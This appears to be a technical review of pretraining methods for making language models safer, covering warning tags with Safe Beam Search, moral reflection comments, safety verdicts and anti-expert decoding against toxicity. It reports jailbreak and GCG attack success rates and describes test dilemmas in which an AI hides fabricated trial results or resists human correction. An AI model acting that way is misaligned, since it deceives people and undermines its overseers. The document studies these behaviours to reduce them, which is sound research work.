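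For toxicity, the evidence on exposure is stronger than the evidence on labels. Wang and colleagues' models, trained on filtered and ordinary text, show that training on toxic sentences makes a model better at recognizing toxicity but, without a mask or penalty, also makes its output more toxic. Li and colleagues' results suggest that exposure also makes a model easier to correct later, up to a point. Their steering and DPO also needed examples of good and bad text, but only after pretraining. Researchers could test the label directly by training two models on the same mixture of C4 and 4chan, one with tags and one without, and then applying the same steering or DPO to both. If the models ended up equally toxic, tagging the pretraining text would have added nothing beyond the exposure.

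## Warning tags inside harmful documents, and decoding that avoids them

A developer can also put the tag inside a bad document instead of in front of it, so that the model learns to predict the tag from the words around it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried this with a warning token while training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They targeted harmful text in general, including instructions for crimes as well as insults, so they mainly tested how often the finished model complied with harmful requests. They also filtered and rewrote much of the training text, which makes it hard to tell how much the tags contributed.

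### Tags that the model learns to predict

Two classifiers scored each document from 0 (safe) to 5, and Maini and colleagues used the higher score because they preferred false alarms to missed harm. Under their scoring guide, the word "damn" is enough for a 1, medical advice without a disclaimer for a 2, a stereotype about a social group for a 3, a slur for a 4, and a violent threat for a 5. One language model they tried as a scorer gave a 4 to an article about home-made robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The classifiers they chose also scored some harmless text as unsafe.

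A program inserts the warning token at random positions in each unsafe passage, adding 5 per cent to its length. A passage of 1,000 tokens gets about 50 warnings, and safe text gets none. The model then trains on all the text, including the warnings, in the ordinary way. Maini and colleagues also tried 3 and 10 per cent, but 5 per cent led to the fewest harmful answers.

Unlike Korbak and colleagues' "good" token, which the developer supplies at the start, a warning token usually comes after some of the text, so its probability reflects what the model has already written. If every position in unsafe text has a 5 per cent chance of holding a warning, an ideal model follows this rule:

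p(warning next | text so far) = 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

A warning probability of 0.04 therefore means an 80 per cent chance that the text is of the kind the classifiers flagged. In effect, the model has a built-in classifier that the developer can use to check an answer as the model writes it.

The tags alone do little to stop the model from writing harmful text. The first warning in an unsafe passage comes at about the twentieth position on average, and ordinary training raises the probability of the words before it just as it would without tags. A model could predict the warnings perfectly and still produce harmful text as often as before. To prevent that, the developer has to use the predictions during generation.

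### How Safe Beam Search works

Ordinary beam search builds several versions of an answer in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Maini and colleagues' Safe Beam Search adds a check for the warning token:

1. Start from the prompt and keep up to k partial answers.
2. Extend each partial answer with several of its most probable next tokens, which gives a larger set of candidates.
3. For each candidate, calculate the probability that the warning token would come next.
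4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest warning probabilities.
5. Keep the k most probable candidates from the other half and go back to step 2.

In an invented example, the search keeps only one partial answer, "My new neighbour is a complete", and considers two ways to continue it:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of a warning after it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
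| idiot | 0.30 | 0.040 | Dropped |
| stranger | 0.10 | 0.002 | Kept |

Ordinary beam search would keep "idiot", which is three times as likely as "stranger". Safe Beam Search drops "idiot" because a warning has become likely, which leaves "stranger" as the only candidate.

The search compares candidates with each other and has no fixed limit on the warning probability. If the second candidate had been "moron", with a warning probability of 0.039, the search would have kept it. When every candidate is harmless, the search still discards half of them, perhaps over tiny differences unrelated to harm.

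The warning signal could also weaken as an answer gets longer. In the training data, an unsafe passage goes 60 tokens without a warning only about 5 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰), so the absence of warnings in the model's own answer counts as evidence that the text is safe. If the wording alone puts the odds of unsafe text at four to one, an ideal model would lower those odds to about one to five after 60 tokens without a warning. Openly harmful wording could outweigh this evidence, but the model might treat borderline text as safe.

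### What each part of the recipe contributed

Maini and colleagues changed the training text in several ways before adding tags. They had a language model turn documents that scored from 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or family conversations. In one example, the caption of a lynching postcard became a parent's explanation of racism to a child. They turned documents that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

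They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Instruction tuning included safety examples for every model, and afterwards the rate was below 2 per cent with or without the new pretraining. They therefore compared the components after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which made the differences visible again.

| Pretraining text and decoding | Attack success rate |
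|---|---|
| Untouched text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| With warning tags and Safe Beam Search added | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The result fits the earlier evidence that filtering weakens recognition, since a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. It is also consistent with the finding that filtered models write less toxic text unprompted, because that test doesn't measure how models respond to harmful requests. However, the filter was extremely strict, and the five-point gap between the two models could partly be chance.

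Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5. Maini and colleagues say that moral lessons brought the largest gain, but their chart shows a drop of only 2.1 points. Their text gives the final rate as 20.0 per cent instead of the chart's 23.0, but that would still be a smaller drop than the other two.

These changes to the text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks stayed between 42.7 and 43.5 per cent, though Maini and colleagues' table doesn't include the tagged model.

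### How much of the gain comes from the tags

The step in the last row of the table lowered the rate by 14.7 points. On harmful prompts given to the models straight after pretraining, the same step lowered it from 28.8 to 11.6 per cent. These are large drops, but the tags were not the only thing that changed.

Maini and colleagues also instruction-tuned the tagged models differently, including some harmful answers with warnings so that the models would keep predicting the token. Their description suggests that the tagged passages were the original unsafe documents. If so, the tagged models had also read harmful text that the filter removed from the other models' training data. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments suggest that such exposure can make a model easier to correct even without labels.

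The decoding changed too. Beam search looks for the most probable answer, whereas ordinary sampling sometimes picks a less likely one. If a refusal is the most probable answer to a harmful request, beam search may find it more reliably even without the warning token. The judge also didn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a poor answer could be scored as safe. Running ordinary beam search on the same tagged model would show how much the warning check adds.

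The 23.0 per cent figure appears both in Maini and colleagues' comparison of training texts and in their comparison of decoding methods, so it probably comes from a model without tags. If so, they give no figure for a tagged model with ordinary decoding. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) gave the released models 50 harmful requests, apparently with ordinary decoding. The version trained on safe and rewritten text but without tags refused the most. The test is small, but the result fits the argument that tags have little effect unless decoding uses them.

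Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tags must be introduced during pretraining. After the mathematics fine-tuning, a model pretrained with tags had an attack success rate of about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for a model given tags only during instruction tuning. They conclude that adding tags late leaves the behaviour learned in pretraining intact. However, the second model had standard pretraining, without the rewritten text, refusal dialogues or moral lessons. Those changes alone had lowered the rate from 38.8 to 23.0 per cent, so they could account for much of the gap. A fairer test would add late tags to a model already trained on the rewritten text.

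### When to introduce the tags

Many of the same researchers then tested when in pretraining to bring in the new material (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). They used the same model size and 600 billion tokens. Three models trained on safe text only for the first 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, then switched to the full recipe. A fourth model stayed on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering.

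| Share of training before the switch | Tokens remaining after it | Average on seven benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| 100% (safe text only) | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The best starting point depended on the decoding method. When the model sampled from its ten most probable tokens at each step, starting at 20 or 60 per cent produced the fewest harmful answers, both straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. With Safe Beam Search, starting at 0 per cent was best. After the mathematics fine-tuning, 20 per cent was best for ordinary sampling and 0 per cent was still best for Safe Beam Search.

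Sam and colleagues suggest that Safe Beam Search needs a reliable link between harmful text and the warning token, and that longer training strengthens this link. To check how the models represented harm, they trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes did best on models that had seen tags from the start. Without tags, an early start helped only slightly. This is some of the clearest evidence that tagging changes the model itself, although the tagged models may also have read more unsafe text.

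For ordinary sampling, they suggest that a model benefits from learning general language first, so that the safety material builds on stable concepts. They didn't test this hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that ordinary sampling doesn't use the warning probabilities. Tagged unsafe text still teaches the model to write unsafe words, so more of it could do harm when decoding doesn't suppress them.

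The GCG attack is an exception to the rule that Safe Beam Search works best with an early start. Models using Safe Beam Search resisted the attack better if they switched at 20 or 60 per cent than if they switched at 0 or 100 per cent. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference.

The experiment also doesn't isolate timing, because a model that switches earlier trains on more rewritten and tagged text. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most of this text weren't always the safest, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. This is reasonable for ordinary sampling, though a moderate amount might work better than a large one. It is less convincing for Safe Beam Search, where the model that had seen the most tags usually did best. Giving every model the same number of tagged tokens at different points in training would separate the effects of timing and quantity.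 The error ranges for harmful answers under ordinary sampling come from repeated sampling, so they don't measure how much the results would change with a second pretraining run.

### What the decoding costs

Safe Beam Search needs much more computation than ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues kept 10 partial answers at a time. The search discards half of its candidates at each step, so it must check at least 20 for every token, whereas ordinary sampling runs the model once per token. A computer can check the candidates in parallel, and the checks on the surviving ones also supply the predictions for the next step, but the work on the discarded ones is wasted.

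It also gives the same answer every time, which is a drawback for creative writing or for a user who wants a second attempt. Like greedy search, it favours the most probable text, so it may make a model repeat itself.

The evidence on refusals of harmless requests is less clear. Maini and colleagues tried 300 harmless requests on sensitive-sounding subjects and found no increase in refusals after their pretraining, although their introduction mentions a modest drawback. They compared the new recipe only with standard pretraining, so the test doesn't show which of the recipe's components affected refusals.

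Sam and colleagues tested Safe Beam Search separately on everyday instructions. They counted both refusals and answers that broke off because the model had written the warning token. A company could replace those broken-off answers with a standard refusal. With Safe Beam Search, an earlier start made the model refuse slightly more of these harmless requests, but more of its remaining answers were helpful. With ordinary sampling, an earlier start slightly reduced refusals. The extra refusals therefore seem to come from using the warning token during decoding, and false alarms in the original safety scores may be one cause. For example, if the classifiers tagged harmless medical advice, the model would learn to predict the warning token there, and the search would avoid useful answers.

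## Written moral comments in place of a tag

Unlike a warning token, a written comment can explain why a passage is bad, in the voice the finished assistant will use. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added such comments, which they call reflections, to the pretraining text of models with up to 3 billion parameters. They wanted the model to learn the assistant's character from the first step of training instead of only in post-training. They also trained models on untouched and filtered versions of the same corpus, so their results are evidence on whether marking bad text works better than deleting it.

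### How the comments enter the training text

The larger corpus had 500 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues scored every document with Maini and colleagues' safety classifier and treated scores of 3 or more as harmful. They added a comment to every harmful document and to an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text. In total, about a tenth of all documents received a comment.

A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the comments. It read each document up to a random point, along with a constitution of 35 numbered articles on subjects such as dignity, harm and honesty. It then wrote a first-person comment, 53 tokens long on average, citing any article that applied. After "Only an idiot would believe that", for example, it might write "I don't want to treat people as stupid for what they believe" and cite an article on dignity. For harmless text, it was instructed to write one short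 sentence acknowledging that nothing was at stake.

Each comment follows a special token that also marks the start of the assistant's turn in a conversation. The model trains on the document and the comment in the ordinary way, but it doesn't train to predict the special token. Minder and colleagues also prevented the rest of the document from using the comment as context. For a document x with a comment r after its k-th token, training therefore maximises

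log p(x) + log p(r | x₁, …, xₖ, assistant token)

As with control tokens, this training does not penalise insults in the document, so an ideal model would continue an abusive web page just as a model trained without the comments would. The comments change what the model writes after the assistant token.

Comments handle a classifier's false alarms better than tags do, because the model that writes them reads each document itself and can treat it as harmless. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore 975 documents that the classifier had given the top score. It confirmed only 2.7 per cent as severe and rated 61 per cent harmless, including source code, spam and safety data sheets. A "bad" tag would be wrong on those harmless documents, and a filter would delete them.

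The comments made up only 0.55 per cent of the training tokens, but writing them took about 13,000 hours of processor time, twice as much as pretraining one of the larger models.

### Five versions of the same model

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The last column gives the smaller models' scores on a test of whether they follow the constitution, on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

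| Version | Harmful documents | Comments | Constitution test, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Ordinary training | None | 26% |
| Filtered | No training | None | 30% |
| Midtraining | Ordinary training | In the last stage only | 28% |
| From the start | Ordinary training | Throughout | 37% |
| From the start and midtraining | Ordinary training | Throughout, then again in the last stage | 36% |

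Midtraining here is the final stage, in which the size of the training updates falls to zero. The documents appeared again in this stage, but only as context for the comments. All five versions then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety. The model that wrote the comments also wrote the answers in these conversations, again following the constitution and citing its articles.

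The constitution test has 678 questions, each with four possible actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. A second test, AIRiskDilemmas, offers two actions. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. Minder and colleagues counted how often a model preferred a risky action such as deception. In both tests they compared the probabilities of the answer options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The results therefore measure which of the listed options a model favours, and its behaviour in a real task could differ.

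At the larger size, the model trained with comments from the start scored 66.7 per cent on the constitution test, compared with 55.2 per cent for the untouched model. It also made far fewer risky choices in the dilemmas, where neither filtering nor late comments produced a comparable gain. The exception was resisting human correction, which the untouched model was the least likely to favour.

The models also ranked values differently. The models trained with comments from the start put truthfulness and justice at the top, while the others put learning and creativity there, neither of which the constitution mentions. Minder and colleagues compared these rankings with one that another language model had drawn from the constitution. The rankings from the two models with early comments matched it on 75 and 65 per cent of pairs, and those from the others on 28 to 32 per cent. With only 16 values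 to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The researchers measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer, by averaging the attack success rate over eight benchmarks. All three versions with comments resisted better than the untouched and filtered models, and the versions with comments in midtraining did best. All five models refused harmless requests about equally often. An earlier forum report by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had found comments from the start safer than comments in midtraining, but it covered only the smaller models and five benchmarks. The later paper found midtraining at least as good at both sizes. Comments in midtraining therefore seem to be enough for refusing harmful requests, though they did little to improve the choices in the dilemmas.

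### A gain that appeared at the larger size

The table gives the advantage of comments from the start, in percentage points. "Hard" questions are the 217 that a small reference model usually got wrong when it was not given the constitution.

| Test | Over untouched, 1.7 billion | Over untouched, 3 billion | Over midtraining, 1.7 billion | Over midtraining, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution, all questions | 11 | 12 | 9 | Similar |
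| Constitution, hard questions | 6 | 18 | 7 | 14 |
| Fewer risky choices in dilemmas | 2 | 18 | 4 | 19 |

On the dilemmas, the larger midtraining model was about a point worse than the untouched one. All five smaller models favoured a risky action in 63 to 67 per cent of dilemmas, so an experiment on only these models would have found almost no effect.

Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of early comments grows with the pretraining budget. They compared only two model sizes, which is weak evidence for a trend, especially because the larger models had both more parameters and five times as much text. The researchers trained each version once, and their error ranges account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. A gap of 18 points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone, but a second run would show how stable it is.

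### Which features of the comments mattered

Minder and colleagues then changed one feature of the comments at a time, using the smaller model. These comparisons help separate the effect of the label from that of the rest of the comment.

| Change to the from-the-start version | Constitution test | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the third person | Close to untouched | Slightly better than untouched |
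| Neutral summaries instead of comments | Close to untouched | Slightly better than untouched |
| No training on the harmful documents, only on their comments | Close to untouched | Slightly better than untouched |
| Comments on harmful documents only | Worse than comments on both | Worse than comments on both |
| Comments on harmless documents only | Worse than comments on both | Worse than comments on both |
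| Comments at the end of the document | Clearly worse than at random points | Marginally worse |
| Reasons for refusing instead of comments | Worse than ordinary comments | Worse than ordinary comments |

The summaries control for the effect of extra text. When summaries that made no moral judgment replaced the comments, most of the gain on the constitution test disappeared. Interrupting documents with well-written remarks therefore can't explain most of the gain.

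The third-person result is harder to reconcile with the idea that labels matter most. The instructions for the third-person comments asked for the same substance and cited articles, so the comments gave the model the same information about what was wrong with a passage. If the model had benefited mainly from learning which text is bad, these comments should have worked about as well as the first-person ones. Their failure suggests that the model benefited from practice at writing moral judgments as "I" after the assistant token, which is close to what it later does when it answers a user.

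Removing the training on harmful documents made the method resemble the loss masking that Wang and colleagues used for toxic text. This version lost most of the gain on the constitution test, although it might seem the better way to teach avoidance. Perhaps a model has to learn harmful text well before a comment on it can teach much, but Minder and colleagues don't establish the cause.

This result also complicates the conclusion about timing. In midtraining, too, the model trained on the comments but not on the documents around them, so that omission, rather than the late timing, could explain part of the midtraining version's weakness. A fairer test would train on both documents and comments in the last stage.

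Commenting only on harmful documents is the closest equivalent to tagging only the bad text, and it did worse than commenting on both harmful and harmless documents. The forum report's reason for including harmless documents is that the model might otherwise associate moral reasoning with harmful content. However, each version that covered only one kind also had about half as many comments, which could explain the drop. Many of the "harmful" documents were also harmless ones flagged by mistake, which made the two groups less distinct.

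The scores in these comparisons fall within a narrow range. On the constitution test, the full method scored 37 per cent and the untouched model 26, one point above guessing. Each version was trained only once, so the order of the weaker variants could easily change with another run. The dilemmas are little help in ranking the variants, because even the full method had almost no effect on the dilemma results at this size. Minder and colleagues haven't repeated the comparisons at the larger size, where the effects were strongest.

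### Why post-training has to match

Before post-training, the comments seemed to have very little effect, even in the larger model. On the constitution test, the version with comments from the start scored 52.1 per cent and the untouched version 49.3, a gap that could be due to chance. After both versions had the same post-training, the gap was 11.5 points. On the dilemmas, the gap grew from 2.8 to 18.2 points.

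Minder and colleagues explain this with the idea of a persona, meaning the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's text. A pretrained model can imitate many speakers. The comments add another speaker, and post-training has to connect the assistant to that speaker rather than to some other mixture of voices. The paper calls this connection persona binding.

To test this, they post-trained the models on the same questions with the original answers from existing datasets, which didn't follow the constitution's style. The advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. On the constitution test and jailbreaks, answers in the constitution's style helped the model trained without comments nearly as much as they helped the model trained with comments from the start.

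The choice of post-training answers also had a large effect. Among the smaller models, the attack success rate was 14 to 19 per cent with matching answers and 35 to 44 per cent with the original ones, a difference of at least 16 points. The five kinds of pretraining differed by less than 6 points when the models had matching answers.

The forum report found that the post-training format was crucial, because the benefit against jailbreaks vanished when post-training used a different token for the assistant's turn. In the later paper, matching that token had only a small effect, and the content and style of the answers mattered much more. Binding is also easy to disturb, since further training on chemistry text weakened the gains unless it included some safety examples.

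A further experiment shows that some knowledge of the constitution carries over from pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed every post-training answer that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions that called for that article. The model pretrained without comments never cited the missing article, because it had never seen it. The model pretrained with comments from the start cited missing articles at 21 per cent of its normal rate, averaged over five articles, so it must have learned about them from the comments. Citing an article is a modest test of values, though, because a model can mention a rule without following it.

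This dependence is a problem for any claim about labels alone. The comments mark a text as harmful, but they also teach the model the constitution's articles, a style of reasoning and the assistant's voice. Post-training then rewards the same style. The filtered model saw the constitution only in post-training, while the models with comments also saw it cited throughout the corpus. The filtered model's lower scores therefore don't show that deleting harmful text is worse than labelling it.

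An untested version that deletes the harmful documents and keeps the comments on the harmless ones would help to separate these explanations. If that model did as well as the full method, the gain would come from the comments' moral content, and developers wouldn't need to keep the harmful text. The version with comments only on harmless documents doesn't settle this, because its corpus still contained the harmful documents, without comments. The tests also didn't measure how much toxic text the models write unprompted, so the results can't be compared with those from the toxicity experiments.

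### Short safety judgments at regular intervals

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used much shorter comments and placed them more often. In its method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier judges each stretch of up to 100 words, and a program inserts the verdict right after that stretch. The verdict is either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with the type of harm. An "Unsafe" verdict comes with the marker that ends a text, so the model learns to stop there. The post-training answers contain the same verdicts. When the finished model answers a user, it judges its own text as it writes and can stop partway through without a special decoding method such as Safe Beam Search.

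The main models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The corpus's publishers had already filtered it for quality and safety, so most verdicts were presumably "Safe". The experiment is better evidence about the habit of checking than about keeping large amounts of bad text.

Li and colleagues separately tested verdicts in pretraining and in post-training. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers under two attacks. In one, the attacker supplies the opening characters of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The other is the automated GCG attack.

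| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | Harmful answers, supplied opening | Harmful answers, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining alone gave no protection, and the GCG result was considerably worse. Most of the improvement came from adding verdicts to post-training. When post-training included verdicts, adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining harmful answers by more than half. This fits Minder and colleagues' finding that post-training has to continue the pattern from pretraining.

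Before post-training, the pretraining verdicts had lowered the share of harmful outputs on a test of harmful sentence completions from 9.9 to 2.9 per cent. Ordinary post-training, with no verdicts in the answers, seems to have taught the model to stop writing verdicts.

Verdicts in pretraining also helped the model recognise unsafe answers written by another model. It detected 80 per cent of them with verdicts only in post-training and 91 per cent with verdicts in both stages, though with slightly more false alarms. The advantage shrank as models grew but was still present at 4 billion parameters, the largest size Li and colleagues tried.

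The standard and marked corpora had both passed the same filter, so comparing these models can't show whether verdicts work better than filtering. To test this, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. A statement that drug B leads to heart failure counts as harmless, since a patient may need to know about side effects. The reverse statement, that heart failure can be caused by drug B, counts as harmful because it answers the question of how to cause heart failure.

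They trained small models with 135 million parameters on different versions of this text and attacked them by supplying the start of an answer:

| Pretraining text | Harmful questions answered under attack | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 73% |
| Every mention of a harmful effect deleted | Near zero | 54% |
| Harmful statements deleted, verdicts added | 7.6% | 75% |

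Deleting the harmful statements wasn't enough, because the model could infer them from the harmless ones. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect prevented this but also removed facts the model needed to answer ordinary questions. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did worse than deleting them, and the model answered 43.0 per cent of harmful questions.

The model with verdicts had them in post-training too, so the table alone doesn't show what the pretraining verdicts contributed. When Li and colleagues used verdicts only in post-training, the model answered 44.2 per cent of harmful questions under attack, compared with 7.6 per cent when they used them in both stages. This is stronger evidence for labels than the constitution experiments provide, because a one-word verdict teaches no moral argument or style that could explain the gain. But it supports adding labels to a filtered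 corpus and doesn't show that a developer should keep the harmful text. The artificial world also has an exact rule for what counts as harmful, which real text lacks.

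## Subtracting a model trained on toxic text

A developer can also train a separate model, called an anti-expert, on toxic text and use it to steer the main one. While the main model writes, the developer lowers the probability of the words that the anti-expert favours. Like Safe Beam Search, this works during generation, but it needs no special training of the main model. The basic experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly used GPT-2. Later work still uses subtraction but often applies it elsewhere, for example to the training data.

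### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined three models: an ordinary base model, an expert fine-tuned on clean comments and an anti-expert fine-tuned on toxic ones. For each next token, the models produce the logits z, z⁺ and z⁻, and the final probabilities are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

α sets the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (P⁺ / P⁻)^α, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

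Suppose the text so far is "My boss is a real" and only four words can come next. The table uses invented logits and an α of 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose.

| Next word | Base logit | Expert logit | Anti-expert logit | Combined logit | Base probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jerk | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| moron | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
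| friend | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| star | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The combined logit for "jerk" is 2.0 + 2 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −1.0. Its exponential is 0.37, and the four exponentials add up to 17.17, so the final probability is 0.02. The total probability of the two insults falls from 62 to 3 per cent. Both fall because the anti-expert has learned to predict both, whereas penalising one insult with the unlikelihood loss could raise the probability of its synonym.

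The ratio can also make nonsense more likely. If the base model gives a word a probability of 0.00001 and the expert gives it 100 times the probability that the anti-expert does, an α of 2 multiplies the word's base probability by 10,000. Liu and colleagues therefore first discard all but the base model's most probable tokens, which together make up 90 per cent of the probability.

### How much comes from the toxic model

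The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. Liu and colleagues tested the combination on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations for each. Diversity is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

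| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Trained further on the cleanest 2% of web documents | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| Expert alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Base and anti-expert, no expert | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| All three, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| All three, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |

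Clean comments alone achieved little. Without the expert, the anti-expert still produced 84 per cent of the full method's reduction, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the toxic text. However, this version replaces the expert with the base model, so the formula becomes softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻). With an α of 2, it triples the base model's logits, which favours words that were already likely. The continuations become more alike, so a set of 25 is less likely to include a toxic one. Some of the reduction may therefore come from lost variety. Liu and colleagues also didn't test amplifying the difference between the expert and the base model without an anti-expert, so the role of clean text isn't fully clear.

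The expert does help keep the text fluent. Both fine-tuned models have learned the style of online comments, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that style. Without the expert, the formula penalises whatever distinguishes comments from GPT-2's usual text, including harmless features. It also fails to penalise an insult if the base model already gives it the same probability as the anti-expert does. In the four-word example, "jerk" would keep a probability of 33 per cent.

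A test with film reviews shows the limits of subtraction more clearly. Liu and colleagues took prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively in all 25 attempts and tried to get positive continuations. Subtracting a model trained on negative reviews succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent when they also added a model trained on positive reviews. Like the unlikelihood loss, subtraction makes unwanted text less likely but doesn't specify what should replace it.

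Human judges found the full method's text as fluent as GPT-2's, and rated it less toxic 10 per cent more often than they rated it more toxic. The difference in toxicity is modest compared with the fall in toxicity probability, but the judges compared single continuations, most of which would have been harmless anyway.

An anti-expert needs little text. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one processor, the method reduced toxicity about as much as the strongest earlier method. The base model can be larger than the models that steer it, and its weights need not be public. OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 Ada gave access to only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, but adjusting their probabilities lowered the model's toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

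### Using a tagged model as a classifier

That strongest earlier method was GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in *GeDi* (2020). It uses a model trained with control tokens to judge text instead of writing it. The tagged model predicts each possible next word twice, once after the "good" token and once after the "bad" one. If good and bad text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(good | text) = p(text | good) / (p(text | good) + p(text | bad))

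Keskar and colleagues had used the same rule to rank the likely sources of a finished sentence. GeDi applies it to every candidate word and multiplies the base model's probability for that word by p(good | text)^ω, where ω sets the strength of the steering. If "jerk" has a probability of 0.17 after the tag "good" and 0.46 after "bad", choosing it as the first word gives a p(good) of 0.27. A small model trained with tags can therefore steer a large model trained without them.

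The two formulas treat toxic words in much the same way but differ on clean ones. Let r be the ratio of a word's probability in good text to its probability in bad text. GeDi's factor is r / (1 + r), which can't exceed 1, so a word with an r of 100 gets almost the same factor as one with an r of 20. The expert and anti-expert use r itself, so the factor keeps growing as a word becomes more typical of clean text.

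Liu and colleagues tested GeDi on their prompts and measured a toxicity probability of 0.217 and a perplexity of 60, both worse than their own method's results. They used the tagged model that GeDi's developers released, which had different training data, so the gap doesn't show that Bayes' rule is the weaker approach.

### Prompting a model to be its own anti-expert

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used one model instead of two. They ran it once on the ordinary prompt and once with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" added in front. This sentence makes threatening words more likely, so any word that gains probability is suspect. If Δ is the word's ordinary probability minus its probability with the added sentence, the method multiplies the ordinary probability by e^(λΔ) when Δ is negative and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

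With a λ of 50, a word whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15 keeps only 8 per cent of its weight. A rarer word that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 keeps 64 per cent, even though it has become ten times as likely. The penalty depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so rare insults avoid most of it.

Schick and colleagues argue against asking directly for harmless text. They say that the models of the time handled negation badly, and that a phrase like "the following text is not racist" implies that someone might think it was. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, found some support for this when they compared the methods on 1,199 strongly toxic prompts, though each model wrote only one continuation per prompt instead of 25.

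| Method, applied to GPT-2 Large | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 27.5 |
| Instruction to be polite and respectful | 58.4% | 28.8 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 35.0% | 24.4 |
| Self-debiasing | 27.8% | 39.3 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 9.8% | 40.5 |
| GeDi | 8.2% | 50.5 |

The polite instruction increased toxicity. Self-debiasing roughly halved it without any training, but the models trained on toxic examples reduced it far more, and the expert and anti-expert raised perplexity hardly more than self-debiasing did. Schick and colleagues also had human annotators judge GPT-2 XL's continuations of 100 prompts. They rated 39 per cent toxic without self-debiasing and 20 per cent with it, and found no loss of fluency. Perspective rated 69 and 31 per cent toxic, so it overstated the amount of toxicity but only slightly overstated the proportional drop.

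Self-debiasing can only work if the model recognises what it should avoid. Schick and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a text was toxic, threatening or obscene. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was right 73 per cent of the time, and the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, was right 87 per cent of the time.

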